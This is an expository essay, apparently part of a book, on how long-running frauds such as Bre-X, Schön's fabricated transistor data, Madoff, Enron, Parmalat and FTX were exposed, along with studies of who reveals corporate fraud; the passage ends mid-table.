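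Miners call adding gold to samples salting. Solid rock is hard to salt, but Bre-X crushed most of each core before sending it to the laboratory, and gold dust is easy to mix into crushed rock. The Northern Miner calculated in *Bre-X's credibility undermined as suspicions mount* that a 13-kilogram sample needs only 32.5 milligrams of gold to reach 2.5 grams per tonne, so one ounce is enough for about 950 samples. Salting 10,000 samples would have taken less than 11 ounces, which cost roughly $3,500 at the price implied by Bre-X's valuation.

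Getting the amounts of gold right was harder. Most salters work crudely and get wildly erratic results, according to The Northern Miner's *Book refutes one-man salting theory*. The consultants who exposed the Busang fraud reported in Business Standard's *Jungle Hideaway For Salting Operation* that the salters there knew the site's geology well enough to add amounts that fitted the geologists' picture of the deposit.

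### Why half a core would have helped

Exploration companies commonly split each core lengthwise, send one half to the laboratory and store the other. If Bre-X had done this, a doubtful investor could have picked some of the stored halves and had them tested. The salters would have had to work gold into solid rock to pass such a test.

Bre-X kept only 20 centimeters of every 2 meters of drill core. Its defenders said the laboratory needed large samples because the gold was unevenly spread, and that gold would fall off if anyone cut the core. The Northern Miner found neither excuse convincing. Half of a 2-meter core weighs about 7 kilograms, enough for nine of the 750-gram tests Bre-X was using. If sawing knocked gold off the core, drilling it out of the ground should have knocked off more.

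The newspaper thought that crushing the core had effectively eliminated the only chance to prove Bre-X's numbers reliable. That may be slightly overstated. Each retained piece would have weighed about 1.4 kilograms, enough for one test. One piece without gold would have meant little, but a few hundred with almost none would have been very hard to explain.

Bre-X had other laboratories recheck some samples, and their results matched the original ones. Rechecking is a good test of whether a laboratory is honest and competent, and Bre-X's main laboratory was both. But it can't detect salting done before the crushed rock is divided, because every laboratory then receives the same added gold. The check had the same flaw as comparing Peregrine's ledger with a bank statement that Wasendorf had forged.

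### What the consultants noticed

Kilborn, the engineering firm that calculated the size of the deposit, typed Bre-X's numbers into its own spreadsheets without verifying them, according to The Northern Miner's *R. vs. Felderhof*, a commentary on a later trial. When the doubts became public, Kilborn pointed out that Bre-X had hired it only to do the calculation, which depended "on the validity of samples and assaying." But investors who saw a respected firm's name on the estimate could easily assume that it had checked the samples too.

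Normet, an Australian firm of metallurgists, came much closer to the truth. In July 1996 it told Bre-X that the gold grains were "mostly rounded with beaded outlines." Gold from solid rock usually has delicate or wiry shapes, while river gold is rounded from tumbling along the bed. The grains were also 0.1 to 0.4 millimeters across, although Bre-X's own geologists had written that much of the gold was too fine to see under a microscope. Small-scale miners sold river gold for cash all over Borneo. A geologist at the American mining company Freeport-McMoRan later called Normet's report "the best description of an alluvial gold grain ever written," but Normet did not ask how river gold had got into the rock.

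Freeport's geologists found problems in the records before they drilled anything. Bre-X, the laboratory and Kilborn each had a database with a different number of samples, which Kilborn could have discovered by comparing the counts. Repeat tests on crushed rock also varied so much that Freeport considered them unusable.

### Drilling next to the old holes

Freeport had agreed to take 15 percent of Busang if it could confirm that the gold was there. It drilled four twin holes at first and eventually seven, each about 1.5 meters from one of Bre-X's holes and pointing the same way. Where Bre-X had reported 1.3 to 5.7 grams per tonne, Freeport's samples averaged 0.06 or less. Natural variation can't plausibly explain why all seven holes found at most a twentieth of the gold Bre-X had reported, even though a single hole can miss a rich patch that its neighbor hit.

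Freeport announced on March 26, 1997, that it had found insignificant amounts of gold, and Bre-X's shares lost 83 percent on Nasdaq the next day. Many of the experts still didn't believe Freeport's results. One analyst suggested that Freeport had sampled its cores badly, or that someone had swapped them for worthless rock. Normet's managing director told a newspaper that if he owned Bre-X shares, he would be "hanging on" to them. Kilborn sent more crushed core to three laboratories, which found gold in it.

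Bre-X had by then hired Strathcona, a Toronto consultancy, to audit its work. When a Bre-X representative asked whether someone could have tampered with the samples, Strathcona's head, Graham Farquharson, said this was "most unlikely" because there were so many, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bre-X Collapses*.

Strathcona drilled six holes beside Bre-X's and guarded the samples closely. It sent 175 of them, chosen from the stretches where Bre-X's results made gold most likely, to laboratories in Indonesia, Australia and Canada. The three laboratories' results agreed, and the highest reading was 0.3 grams per tonne. In a report that Freeport-McMoRan (1997) quoted to its investors, Strathcona concluded that the gold in Bre-X's samples had come from somewhere else, through "falsification and misrepresentation of many thousands of samples." Bre-X's shares reopened in Toronto at 6 cents.

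The drilling program cost about $1 million, according to CIM MES. Any of the large mining companies interested in Busang could have afforded that, though they would have needed Bre-X's permission to drill.

### Who salted the samples

Strathcona suspected that someone it couldn't identify had salted the samples on their way to the laboratory, probably in the river town of Samarinda, where they sat in a warehouse for weeks or months.

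Michael de Guzman, Bre-X's chief geologist, fell from a helicopter on his way to Busang on March 19, 1997, in an apparent suicide. The Independent reported that a private investigation had concluded he salted the samples. The Northern Miner doubted the popular story that de Guzman bought gold from a villager and a colleague threw it into sample bags on a pool table. That crude method would probably have given erratic results, so it would not explain how the fraud lasted so long.

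Canadian police dropped their criminal investigation in 1999. John Felderhof, Bre-X's vice-chairman, always denied involvement. In 2007 a judge found him not guilty of eight securities offenses, according to the OSC's *Ontario Court of Justice finds John Bernard Felderhof not guilty*. The judge agreed that Bre-X's announcements had been false. But he found that Felderhof had taken reasonable care, partly because so many reputable professionals had also missed the salting, as The Northern Miner's *Felderhof acquitted* reports.

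The judge's reasoning seems fair to Felderhof, since it is hard to blame him for missing what independent specialists missed. But their failure is weaker evidence that the signs were hard to see, because several of the professionals the judge listed, including the laboratory, had no reason to look for salting.

### Transistors one molecule thick

Jan Hendrik Schön worked in New Jersey at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. He studied transistors, switches that use a voltage on one electrode, the gate, to control the current between two others. In most computer chips the current flows through silicon, but Schön reported making transistors from a layer of organic material one molecule thick. He then reported diluting the layer with molecules that don't conduct, and making transistors from single molecules.

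If this had worked, engineers could have shrunk electronics about as far as they can go. Schön also claimed to have turned plastics into superconductors, which carry current without resistance, and organic crystals into lasers. By 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days, according to *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022). *Science* named some of his work among that year's breakthroughs.

Schön had 20 coauthors on the papers that later came under suspicion, but most of them could not vouch for his measurements. Some grew crystals or supplied other materials, while Schön built nearly all the devices and measured them alone. He also added a crucial insulating layer using a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate. Bertram Batlogg, the senior coauthor, asked for more data and experimental details but never went to Konstanz to watch, according to Physics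 Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

The journals relied on the same data. The science reporter Eugenie Samuel Reich obtained letters between editors and reviewers about 17 of Schön's submissions, according to a review of her book in American Scientist (2009). *Science* published his papers more than 25 percent faster than its average, and at least once accepted a paper after a single referee's report, against its own policy. Careful referees also helped him. When they asked whether he had checked for a particular effect, he learned what would convince a skeptic and sent them fabricated data to match, much as Madoff supplied fake trading records.

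### The same noise in three figures

In the spring of 2002, researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that two of Schön's graphs looked alike. The graphs, one published in *Nature* and the other in *Science*, described transistors made of different materials. Any real measurement contains small random variations called noise, but parts of the two graphs had identical noise. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found some of the same noise in an older graph for a third material, as Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes.

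Even if two devices behave alike, their noise should differ. If a curve moves up or down at random 20 times, the chance that a second curve makes the same 20 moves is about one in a million. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and he published a correction. This excuse was plausible for one pair of graphs, but Sohn and McEuen soon found two more sets.

Bell Labs set up a committee of five scientists under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) covers 24 allegations. The committee found misconduct in 16, called another 6 troubling but not proven, and found that the other 2 had no clear connection to published work. It cleared all of Schön's coauthors of misconduct.

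The committee couldn't check the results directly. Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, saying his old computer had run out of space, and had kept no proper laboratory records. He had no working devices left, and the machine in Konstanz no longer produced such good insulating layers.

Drafts of Schön's papers still contained the numbers behind the graphs. In a paper on a superconducting plastic, the committee found that two curves supposedly from different conditions matched at all but one point when one curve was divided by 3.96. In another paper, Schön's data fitted a bell curve so closely that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get that fit. Analysts saw the same kind of suspicious smoothness in Madoff's returns.

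Schön admitted replacing some data with mathematical functions. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee. He maintained that he had observed the effects themselves. Bell Labs fired him, and he later lost his doctorate.

### Why failed replications were not enough

Other laboratories had been trying to reproduce Schön's results for much of this time. Doug Natelson, a physicist at Rice University, tried and failed to make the superconducting plastic. "Our devices just didn't act like their devices," he told Garisto, but he was new to the field and knew the fault might be his. Reich counted people in dozens of laboratories who had tried to replicate the results, yet only a couple of researchers became whistleblowers, according to Science 2.0's *Jan Hendrik Schön World Class Physics Fraud Gets Last Laugh*.

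Failure to reproduce a result was weak evidence of fraud because experiments in this field depend heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepares the sample. Goodstein (2002) wrote in *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* that a failed attempt is "not considered proof of anything." Suppose that one spectacular claim in 100 is a fabrication, and that other laboratories fail to reproduce even the honest ones 80 percent of the time in the first year. One failure should raise a physicist's estimate of the chance of fabrication from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent. Ten failures should raise it to about 9 percent, or less if all ten laboratories lack the same technique.

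Freeport's blank holes were much more informative than a failed attempt to reproduce Schön's devices, because Bre-X had made a claim about a particular place and the rock was still there. Freeport drilled twin holes 1.5 meters from where Bre-X had reported plenty of gold, and finding gold there would have taken no special skill. Schön had thrown away or broken his devices, so the equivalent of a twin hole would have been a working device in another laboratory. John Singleton of Oxford tried to get one and couldn't, according to Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?*.

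The two methods also established different things. Drilling showed that there was no gold, but investigators needed the foreign grains in Bre-X's samples to show that someone had cheated. The duplicated graphs showed that Schön had cheated and left open whether plastics can superconduct. The committee declined to judge whether his claimed effects were real.

Scientists disagreed about how much credit replication deserves. MRS Bulletin (2002), a materials science journal, wrote that attempts to reproduce the results had identified the flawed work. Those attempts did make people suspicious, which may have led them to look at the graphs more closely. But Bell Labs appointed its committee after physicists reported the duplicated figures. If Schön had generated fresh noise for each graph, other physicists might have slowly lost interest in his results without learning that he had made them up.

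### What reviewers can check

Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, did not think the referees should have caught Schön, because they have to assume authors are acting in good faith. He thought screening every paper for fraud would greatly damage science. He was mostly right about referees, who are usually unpaid and see one manuscript at a time. A referee for *Science* had no particular reason to compare the graphs in Schön's manuscript with those in his *Nature* papers.

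But it is a poor argument against all checking. Journals can require authors to submit the numbers behind their graphs, and a computer can compare them with one another and with those in earlier papers. Such a comparison would have found the factor of 3.96 in seconds. Journals can also ask authors to keep their raw data and, when possible, a working sample. A forger can invent raw data too, but that takes more work and gives investigators more to examine.

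Coauthors can do things that referees can't, such as watching an experiment, but it would be unreasonable to expect this of all of them. Christian Kloc, who grew crystals for Schön, also sent them to groups around the world and could not watch every measurement. Brinkman, writing for the American Physical Society, agreed with the committee that making every author answer for everything is unworkable. Within months, the society adopted new guidelines on coauthors' responsibilities, according to Physics Today's *New APS Ethics Guidelines Address Research Misconduct and Professional Responsibilities* (2003). Bell Labs began requiring its researchers to archive computer records and post manuscripts internally for comment.

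A sensible compromise is to check more carefully when more depends on the result. The committee wondered whether Batlogg should have insisted on exceptional validation for extraordinary claims. A trip to Konstanz would have taken him a few days, while other physicists spent months trying to copy devices that no coauthor had seen working.

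## Payments that come due: why long frauds collapse

Madoff was in a more dangerous position than Schön or Bre-X because he had promised to return his clients' money when they asked for it. He could answer a question about their shares with a forged statement, but a client who asked for $1 million could check with her own bank whether it had arrived. Schön never had to deliver a working transistor by a particular date, and Bre-X would have had to deliver gold only after somebody built a mine.

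When a client withdraws $1 million from a fund, the payment is a kind of independent confirmation, but only that the fund could get hold of that sum. It doesn't show that the fund has the rest of her money or earned what it paid her. A Ponzi scheme can make such payments for years out of other clients' deposits.

### A Ponzi scheme year by year

Suppose an operator promises 20 percent a year, takes in $100 million of new deposits every year and keeps the money in a bank account that pays no interest. Each year he adds 20 percent to the balances on his clients' statements, and they withdraw a quarter of the new total. That year's deposits start earning their supposed returns the following year. So:

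withdrawals = 0.25 × 1.2 × last year's stated balances

stated balances = 0.75 × 1.2 × last year's stated balances + new deposits

cash = last year's cash + new deposits − withdrawals

In year 3, for example, the clients' stated balances grow on paper from $190 million to $228 million. The clients withdraw $57 million, and new deposits raise the remaining $171 million to $271 million.

| Year | Withdrawals ($ million) | Cash at year's end | Stated balances |
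|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 170 | 190 |
| 3 | 57 | 213 | 271 |
| 4 | 81 | 232 | 344 |
| 5 | 103 | 229 | 410 |
| 6 | 123 | 206 | 469 |
| 7 | 141 | 165 | 522 |
| 8 | 157 | 109 | 570 |
| 9 | 171 | 38 | 613 |
| 10 | 184 requested | 46 short | |

The scheme is insolvent from year 2, when it owes $190 million and has $170 million, but its cash keeps growing until year 4. It pays every withdrawal in full for nine years. In year 10 the clients ask for $184 million, and the operator has only $138 million, including that year's deposits.

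Changing one assumption at a time moves the date:

| Change | Year the cash runs out |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Deposits stop after year 5 | 7 |
| Clients withdraw half their balances each year from year 6 | 7 |
| Deposits grow by 10 percent a year | 13 |
| Clients withdraw only a tenth of their balances each year | 14 |
| The operator promises 10 percent instead of 20 | 15 |
| Deposits grow by 20 percent a year | Never |

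Patient clients delay the collapse but make it worse. If they withdraw only a tenth each year, by the end of year 13 the operator owes them $2.1 billion but has only $26 million.

Artzrouni (2009), in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*, worked out the general condition for a fund to survive when money flows continuously. The fund's cash grows with the interest it actually earns and with new deposits, and shrinks with withdrawals, which depend on the promised return. If the operator starts with nothing and earns less than he promises, the fund survives only if deposits grow faster than the promised return, because every dollar a client leaves in the fund becomes a debt that grows at the promised rate. *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (2026) gives exact formulas for year-by-year versions.

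Nobody can meet this condition for long. At 20 percent growth, the operator in the example would need almost $20 billion of new deposits in year 30. Artzrouni found that an operator could avoid collapse by putting in a great deal of his own money. To promise 15 percent on deposits of $1 million a year, while earning 4 percent and paying out 12 percent of balances each year, he would need to contribute $275 million, which would leave him worse off than if he had kept the money.

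Artzrouni also fitted the model to the scheme of Charles Ponzi, who in 1920 promised to double Bostonians' money in 90 days. Ponzi collected about $10 million in seven months, and his daily takings grew from roughly $3,000 to $200,000. By the end he owed about $12 million and had perhaps $7.8 million. If his takings had stayed at $200,000 a day, he would have run out of money in about nine months. The fit is crude, because Artzrouni had to infer how quickly investors withdrew, but it illustrates that deposits only have to stop growing, not fall, for a scheme to collapse.

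Artzrouni suggested that regulators could use such a model to predict what will happen to a suspicious fund. But they would need to know the fund's deposits and withdrawals, and if they could get those figures from its bank, they would have little need for the model.

### Madoff runs short of cash

Madoff kept his clients' money in a Chase Manhattan Bank account and paid withdrawals from it, according to his guilty plea in CNNMoney's *Read what Madoff told the judge* (2009). Most clients' statements showed returns of 10 to 17 percent a year, low enough to help a Ponzi scheme last. He still nearly ran out of money at least twice before 2008, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2013) of five of his employees, whom a jury later convicted.

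Madoff's first crisis came in 1992, when the SEC shut down the unregistered company that had placed its customers' money with him. He had to return more than $300 million, but the account held less than $9 million. One client gave him $150 million in cash. Others transferred securities worth about $190 million, which he used as collateral for loans.

By early November 2005 Madoff's account was down to about $13 million, with hundreds of millions of dollars of withdrawals due. He couldn't sell shares to cover them, as a real fund manager would, because he hadn't bought any. One client sent him $125 million, and an employee arranged a $145 million loan using another client's bonds as security. Madoff also paid about $262 million of withdrawals from his market-making firm's account and drew about $270 million from a credit line at another bank.

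Outsiders could only guess at how much cash Madoff had. Markopolos testified that a colleague learned in June 2005 that Madoff was trying to borrow from a large European bank, which was a good clue that he was short of money. Markopolos thought Madoff was also short of money in 2007, because a new fund was offering investors borrowed money to put into his strategy, but this seems to have been wrong. On one day in January 2007, Madoff's account at JPMorgan took in $757 million. The balance generally rose until August 2008, when it peaked at about $5.6 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014), a settlement in which the bank admitted failures in monitoring him.

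Even at that peak, Madoff had only about 9 cents for every dollar of the $65 billion his clients thought they had at the end. During the financial crisis that autumn, many funds needed cash. Markopolos thinks they went to Madoff first because they trusted him. He supposedly held shares in large companies, which were easy to sell, while other managers held assets that had no buyers.

On November 3, Madoff had about $487 million and faced withdrawal requests for more than $1.4 billion. He again asked clients for help, and one sent $181 million in bonds. One of Madoff's employees asked JPMorgan for a $200 million loan, supposedly to take advantage of low share prices. His banker there had told colleagues that Madoff's firm was "doing well financially," and Madoff was on track to get the loan before someone dropped the request, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan's Madoff Banker Backed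 $200 Million Loan in 2008*. The loan would not have saved him, since by early December he had about $295 million against withdrawal requests for $1.455 billion. He confessed within days.

### Enron's last weeks

Enron had real pipelines, power plants and a large trading business, so unlike Madoff, it didn't need a constant supply of new investors. But it needed lenders and trading partners to trust that it would pay them, and they relied on its credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Some of Enron's contracts contained rating triggers, which made debts payable early or required Enron to post cash as security if its rating fell too far. The most important threshold was between "investment grade" and "junk." Enron's former president told Senate staff that the company's business model didn't exist below investment grade, according to the Senate Committee on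 Governmental Affairs' *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003).

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. Nine days later it drew down its entire $3 billion credit line. That day the rating agency Fitch warned that a continued loss of confidence would reduce Enron's access to money, according to Pellecchia (2002), who testified for the agency. On November 8, Enron disclosed that it had overstated its profits by more than half a billion dollars since 1997, according to Senator Lieberman (2002).

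Enron hoped for a merger with Dynegy, a smaller Houston rival, that would bring in $1.5 billion immediately. Moody's, another rating agency, thought Dynegy could back out too easily and decided on November 7 to cut Enron to junk. When it told Enron the next morning, Enron's banks offered to put $500 million into the deal, and the parties removed some of the conditions that would have let Dynegy withdraw. Moody's then lowered the rating only to the bottom of investment grade, according to *Testimony of John Diaz* (2002). The Senate staff concluded that Moody's had changed its decision because of new information, not improper pressure. The promises from the banks and Dynegy gave Enron about three more weeks.

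On November 19, Enron disclosed that an earlier downgrade had triggered early repayment of a $690 million debt. If its rating fell to junk, it might have to repay, refinance or sell another $3.9 billion of obligations, mostly to cover the debts of two affiliates it had kept off its accounts, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* (2001). A research note from the investment bank CSFB, *10-Q Raises Further Concerns* (2001), counted about $9.3 billion of obligations due within a year. Its analysts thought Enron had apparently only just noticed the trigger on the $690 million debt.

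Enron got an extension on that debt until mid-December, according to CNNMoney's *Enron in talks with lenders* (2001). The rating agency Standard & Poor's said Enron should have enough cash to last until the merger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron's Shares Fall on Debt Concerns*. Eight days later, on November 28, Standard & Poor's and Moody's cut Enron's credit rating to junk. Dynegy canceled the merger, and Enron suspended all payments except those needed for its core operations, according to de Rouffignac's *Enron warns creditors after Dynegy deal collapses* (2001). Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

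Senator Peter Fitzgerald called Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, perhaps the most accomplished confidence man since Charles Ponzi. He said Enron had paid off maturing debts by borrowing more until new lenders became hard to find (the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Collapse of Enron* (2005)). The comparison to Ponzi fits Enron's borrowing but not the whole company, which had valuable businesses. Enron admitted to overstating its profits before the largest debts came due, so its false accounts were not exposed by a missed payment, and the admission helped scare away the people whose money it needed.

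### Parmalat and FTX

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, said in late 2003 that it had about €4 billion in cash and other assets it could sell quickly. On December 8 it failed to repay a €150 million bond. It blamed a fund in the Cayman Islands for not returning its money, and paid a few days later. With €4 billion available, it should not have needed the fund's money to repay the bond. Analysts had already wondered why it kept borrowing when it had so much cash.

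On December 19, Parmalat announced that Bank of America had disowned a document showing €3.95 billion in an account of one of its subsidiaries. The account didn't exist, and an auditor had accepted a forged confirmation of it, much as auditors later did with Wirecard's missing cash. Parmalat sought protection from its creditors within a week, and accountants put its net debt at about €14 billion, compared with the €1.8 billion it had reported. The missed payment had given everyone an urgent reason to ask the bank about the document.

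FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange in the Bahamas run by Sam Bankman-Fried, held coins and cash for its customers. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that his trading firm, Alameda Research, had much of its wealth in a token FTX had created. The head of a rival exchange then said he would sell his holdings of the token. Customers withdrew about $5 billion on November 6 alone, by Bankman-Fried's account. FTX stopped paying two days later and filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

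Alameda had been spending the customers' money, and about $8 billion was missing. John Ray, who took over as chief executive, later told the court that FTX's main exchange had 105 bitcoins left when it owed customers nearly 100,000. Accounting firms had approved FTX's accounts for the previous year. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

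### When a missed payment is evidence of fraud

A company that can't pay its debts may still be honest. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $100 million of sound loans. If all the depositors want their money this week, it has to sell the loans in a hurry, perhaps for 80 cents on the dollar. That leaves it with $90 million, so it fails, although it would have paid everybody if they had waited. Rating triggers can do the same to a company by making its debts payable just when lenders are most nervous.

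A missed payment is stronger evidence of fraud when the company claimed to hold assets it could sell quickly. Banks openly lend out deposits, so failing to pay everyone during a run is little evidence of dishonesty. Enron claimed to own power plants and long-term contracts, which take time to sell. But Madoff claimed to hold shares in large companies or Treasury bills, and an honest manager with $65 billion of those could have raised $1.5 billion within days.

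FTX's customers also had good reason to treat a delay as evidence of fraud. FTX had told them that it was holding their assets for them, so it should have been able to return those assets however many people asked. A shortage of ready cash, which Bankman-Fried has argued was the exchange's only problem, should not have prevented this. FTX's bankruptcy managers eventually recovered enough to offer most customers more than their accounts had been worth in November 2022, partly because FTX's investments rose in value.

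Demands for payment are also an unreliable way to catch a fraud early. Madoff's scheme lasted for decades and collapsed in the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, when clients needed cash for reasons unrelated to him. Without the crisis, it might have lasted years longer. A more cautious operator can require clients to leave their money in the fund for several years, as some honest funds do because their investments are hard to sell. Theranos did not face withdrawals because its investors were shareholders, who have no general right to ask for their money back.

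### Testing a fund with a surprise withdrawal

An investor who doubts a fund could test it by asking for some of her money back. In the year-by-year example, the scheme would have paid a client who asked for an extra $1 million in year 9, a year before it collapsed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fund in 100 is a Ponzi scheme, and that 2 percent of Ponzi schemes would fail to pay a small request on time, compared with 0.1 percent of honest funds that hold easily sold assets. A prompt payment would then lower the chance that this fund is a Ponzi scheme only from 1 percent to 0.98 percent, while a late one would raise it to about 17 percent.

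Madoff kept paying withdrawals until nearly the end. One investment firm had at least $400 million with him. After his arrest, the son of the firm's founder said it had withdrawn some of its money in recent months without trouble, according to a news report reproduced by Ajamie LLP. JPMorgan had grown suspicious by October 2008, when an analyst couldn't confirm that Madoff's assets existed. The bank cut its own investment in his feeder funds from $369 million to $81 million before the arrest. These withdrawals protected JPMorgan but didn't alert anyone else to the fraud.

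Withdrawal requests are harder to meet when they are larger and come with less notice, especially if several clients make them at once. In November 2005, with $13 million in the account, Madoff might have failed to pay an extra $300 million by the next day, but in August 2008 he could have paid $5 billion. His biggest test came in 1992, when he had to find more than 30 times what was in the account. He had time to get the money from other clients, and the repayment reassured the SEC.

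A test withdrawal works better if the investor also checks where the money came from. A Madoff client could have asked which shares he had sold to pay her and confirmed the sale with the Depository Trust Company, or asked him to transfer the shares themselves to another broker. He could have bought a few million dollars' worth of shares to satisfy one client, but not the $65 billion worth needed to satisfy all of them.

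The SEC could have asked JPMorgan for the records of Madoff's account there without waiting for him to run short of money. About $150 billion had passed through the account since 1986, and Madoff had not used it to buy the shares he promised his clients. When the SEC asked for a list of his firm's bank accounts, an employee left this one out. The JPMorgan banker responsible for Madoff until early 2008 thought the account was mainly for rent and other routine expenses and probably held tens of millions of dollars.

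## Who exposes fraud, how much stays hidden, and what the cases share

Clients' withdrawal requests brought down Madoff, Freeport's drilling exposed Bre-X, and a newspaper and a company lawyer began to expose Wirecard. A few famous cases can't show who usually exposes fraud, so three economists looked for an answer in a much larger sample of frauds at big American companies.

### Who revealed 216 frauds

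*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed from 1996 to 2004. Law firms sue almost automatically when a large company's shares plunge, so this list should contain nearly every serious fraud that became public, along with many weak claims. The economists kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. After a few more exclusions, 216 cases remained. Strictly speaking, these are allegations, because the companies settled before a verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

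They then read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had set off the events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose article had also prompted Chanos's research, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. Share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the dates they picked, which suggests that they usually identified the right moment.

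Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves, mostly after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Other people revealed the remaining 152:

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
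| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to check companies' accounts, together revealed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. Industry regulators, such as those for aviation or medicines, revealed more than the SEC, although accounting isn't their subject. They sometimes find fraud while checking something else.

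The figure for short sellers is a high estimate. News reports credited them with only 5 cases, and the economists reassigned 17 more to them because short selling had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke. That shows short sellers suspected something, but not that they told anyone. The figure for employees may be too low, because a reporter who seems to have found a fraud alone may have had a secret source inside the company.

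### Access, rewards and punishment

Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, while a short seller has to search through hundreds of companies' reports. Dyck and colleagues estimated that access to inside information made a given type of person 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who revealed a fraud. A financial reward added 23 points. The effect of access faded when they gave more weight to the biggest cases, perhaps because a huge fraud is worth the effort of investigating from outside.

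The best evidence on rewards comes from health care. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers, and the government pays for a lot of health care. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds at health care companies but only 14 percent elsewhere. Three successful claims paid an average of $46.7 million.

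Weak lawsuits made up a smaller share of the total in health care than in other industries, which suggests that such prizes don't lead to more false accusations. Health care workers might be better placed to see fraud, or more troubled by it, so the economists adjusted for how hierarchical each industry was and whether it was regulated. The gap in employee whistleblowing remained, but it rests on 26 employees, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

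Most employees can't expect a reward for exposing fraud, and their careers usually suffer badly. Of the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities cut. Many said they would not do it again. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz had a similar experience after speaking up at Theranos.

Auditors have excellent access but a poor incentive to reveal fraud. Half of the 16 auditors who revealed one lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors when someone else outside management revealed it. The auditors who revealed fraud did not clearly win more new clients to make up for the loss. Journalists who revealed fraud did better. None of the 17 whose careers the economists could follow had moved to a worse job a year later, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues.

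Auditors' share of these cases rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, but Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had also just collapsed, which must have frightened other firms. The data can't separate these explanations. The act also gave whistleblowers more protection against dismissal, yet employees' share fell from 18 percent to 13 percent. A legal right to keep a job may not help much if colleagues shun you or the company goes bankrupt. Dyck and colleagues recommended extending cash rewards for whistleblowers to corporate fraud in general, and in 2010 Congress created a program that pays people whose tips lead to large SEC penalties.

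### Frauds against employers

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, internal audits 15 percent, management reviews 13 percent and external audits no more than about 3 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent.

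The frauds in this sample are very different from those at Enron and Wirecard. In 90 percent of the cases, someone stole or misused the employer's assets, and only 6 percent involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, which an external auditor of a large company would normally consider too small to matter. The employer is also the victim, and usually wants to catch the thief. Management review is therefore a sensible defense against a clerk who invents suppliers, but it won't help much if the chief executive is falsifying the profits.

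The typical fraud in the ACFE's sample lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, while those involving false financial statements lasted 24. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 for ordinary employees, presumably because fewer people can check an executive's work. In both studies, employees are an important source of information and external auditors find relatively little.

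### An accidental experiment at Arthur Andersen

Neither study can count undetected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there are by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who were afraid of taking on another Enron. Reporters and short sellers also looked for the next scandal among those clients.

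Suppose that 1,000 companies used Andersen and 1,000 used other auditors, and that 90 companies in each group were committing fraud. The intense scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposes all 90. Ordinary scrutiny of the other companies exposes 30. An economist who sees only the 90 and the 30 can reason that the other companies probably had 90 frauds too, so ordinary scrutiny must catch 30 out of 90, or one third. In general:

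share of frauds normally caught = rate of exposure at other companies ÷ rate of exposure at Andersen's former clients

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies could not have known about the extra scrutiny when they started. They used four measures of misconduct. The totals and ratios they published imply these counts:

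| | Andersen's former clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors revealed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
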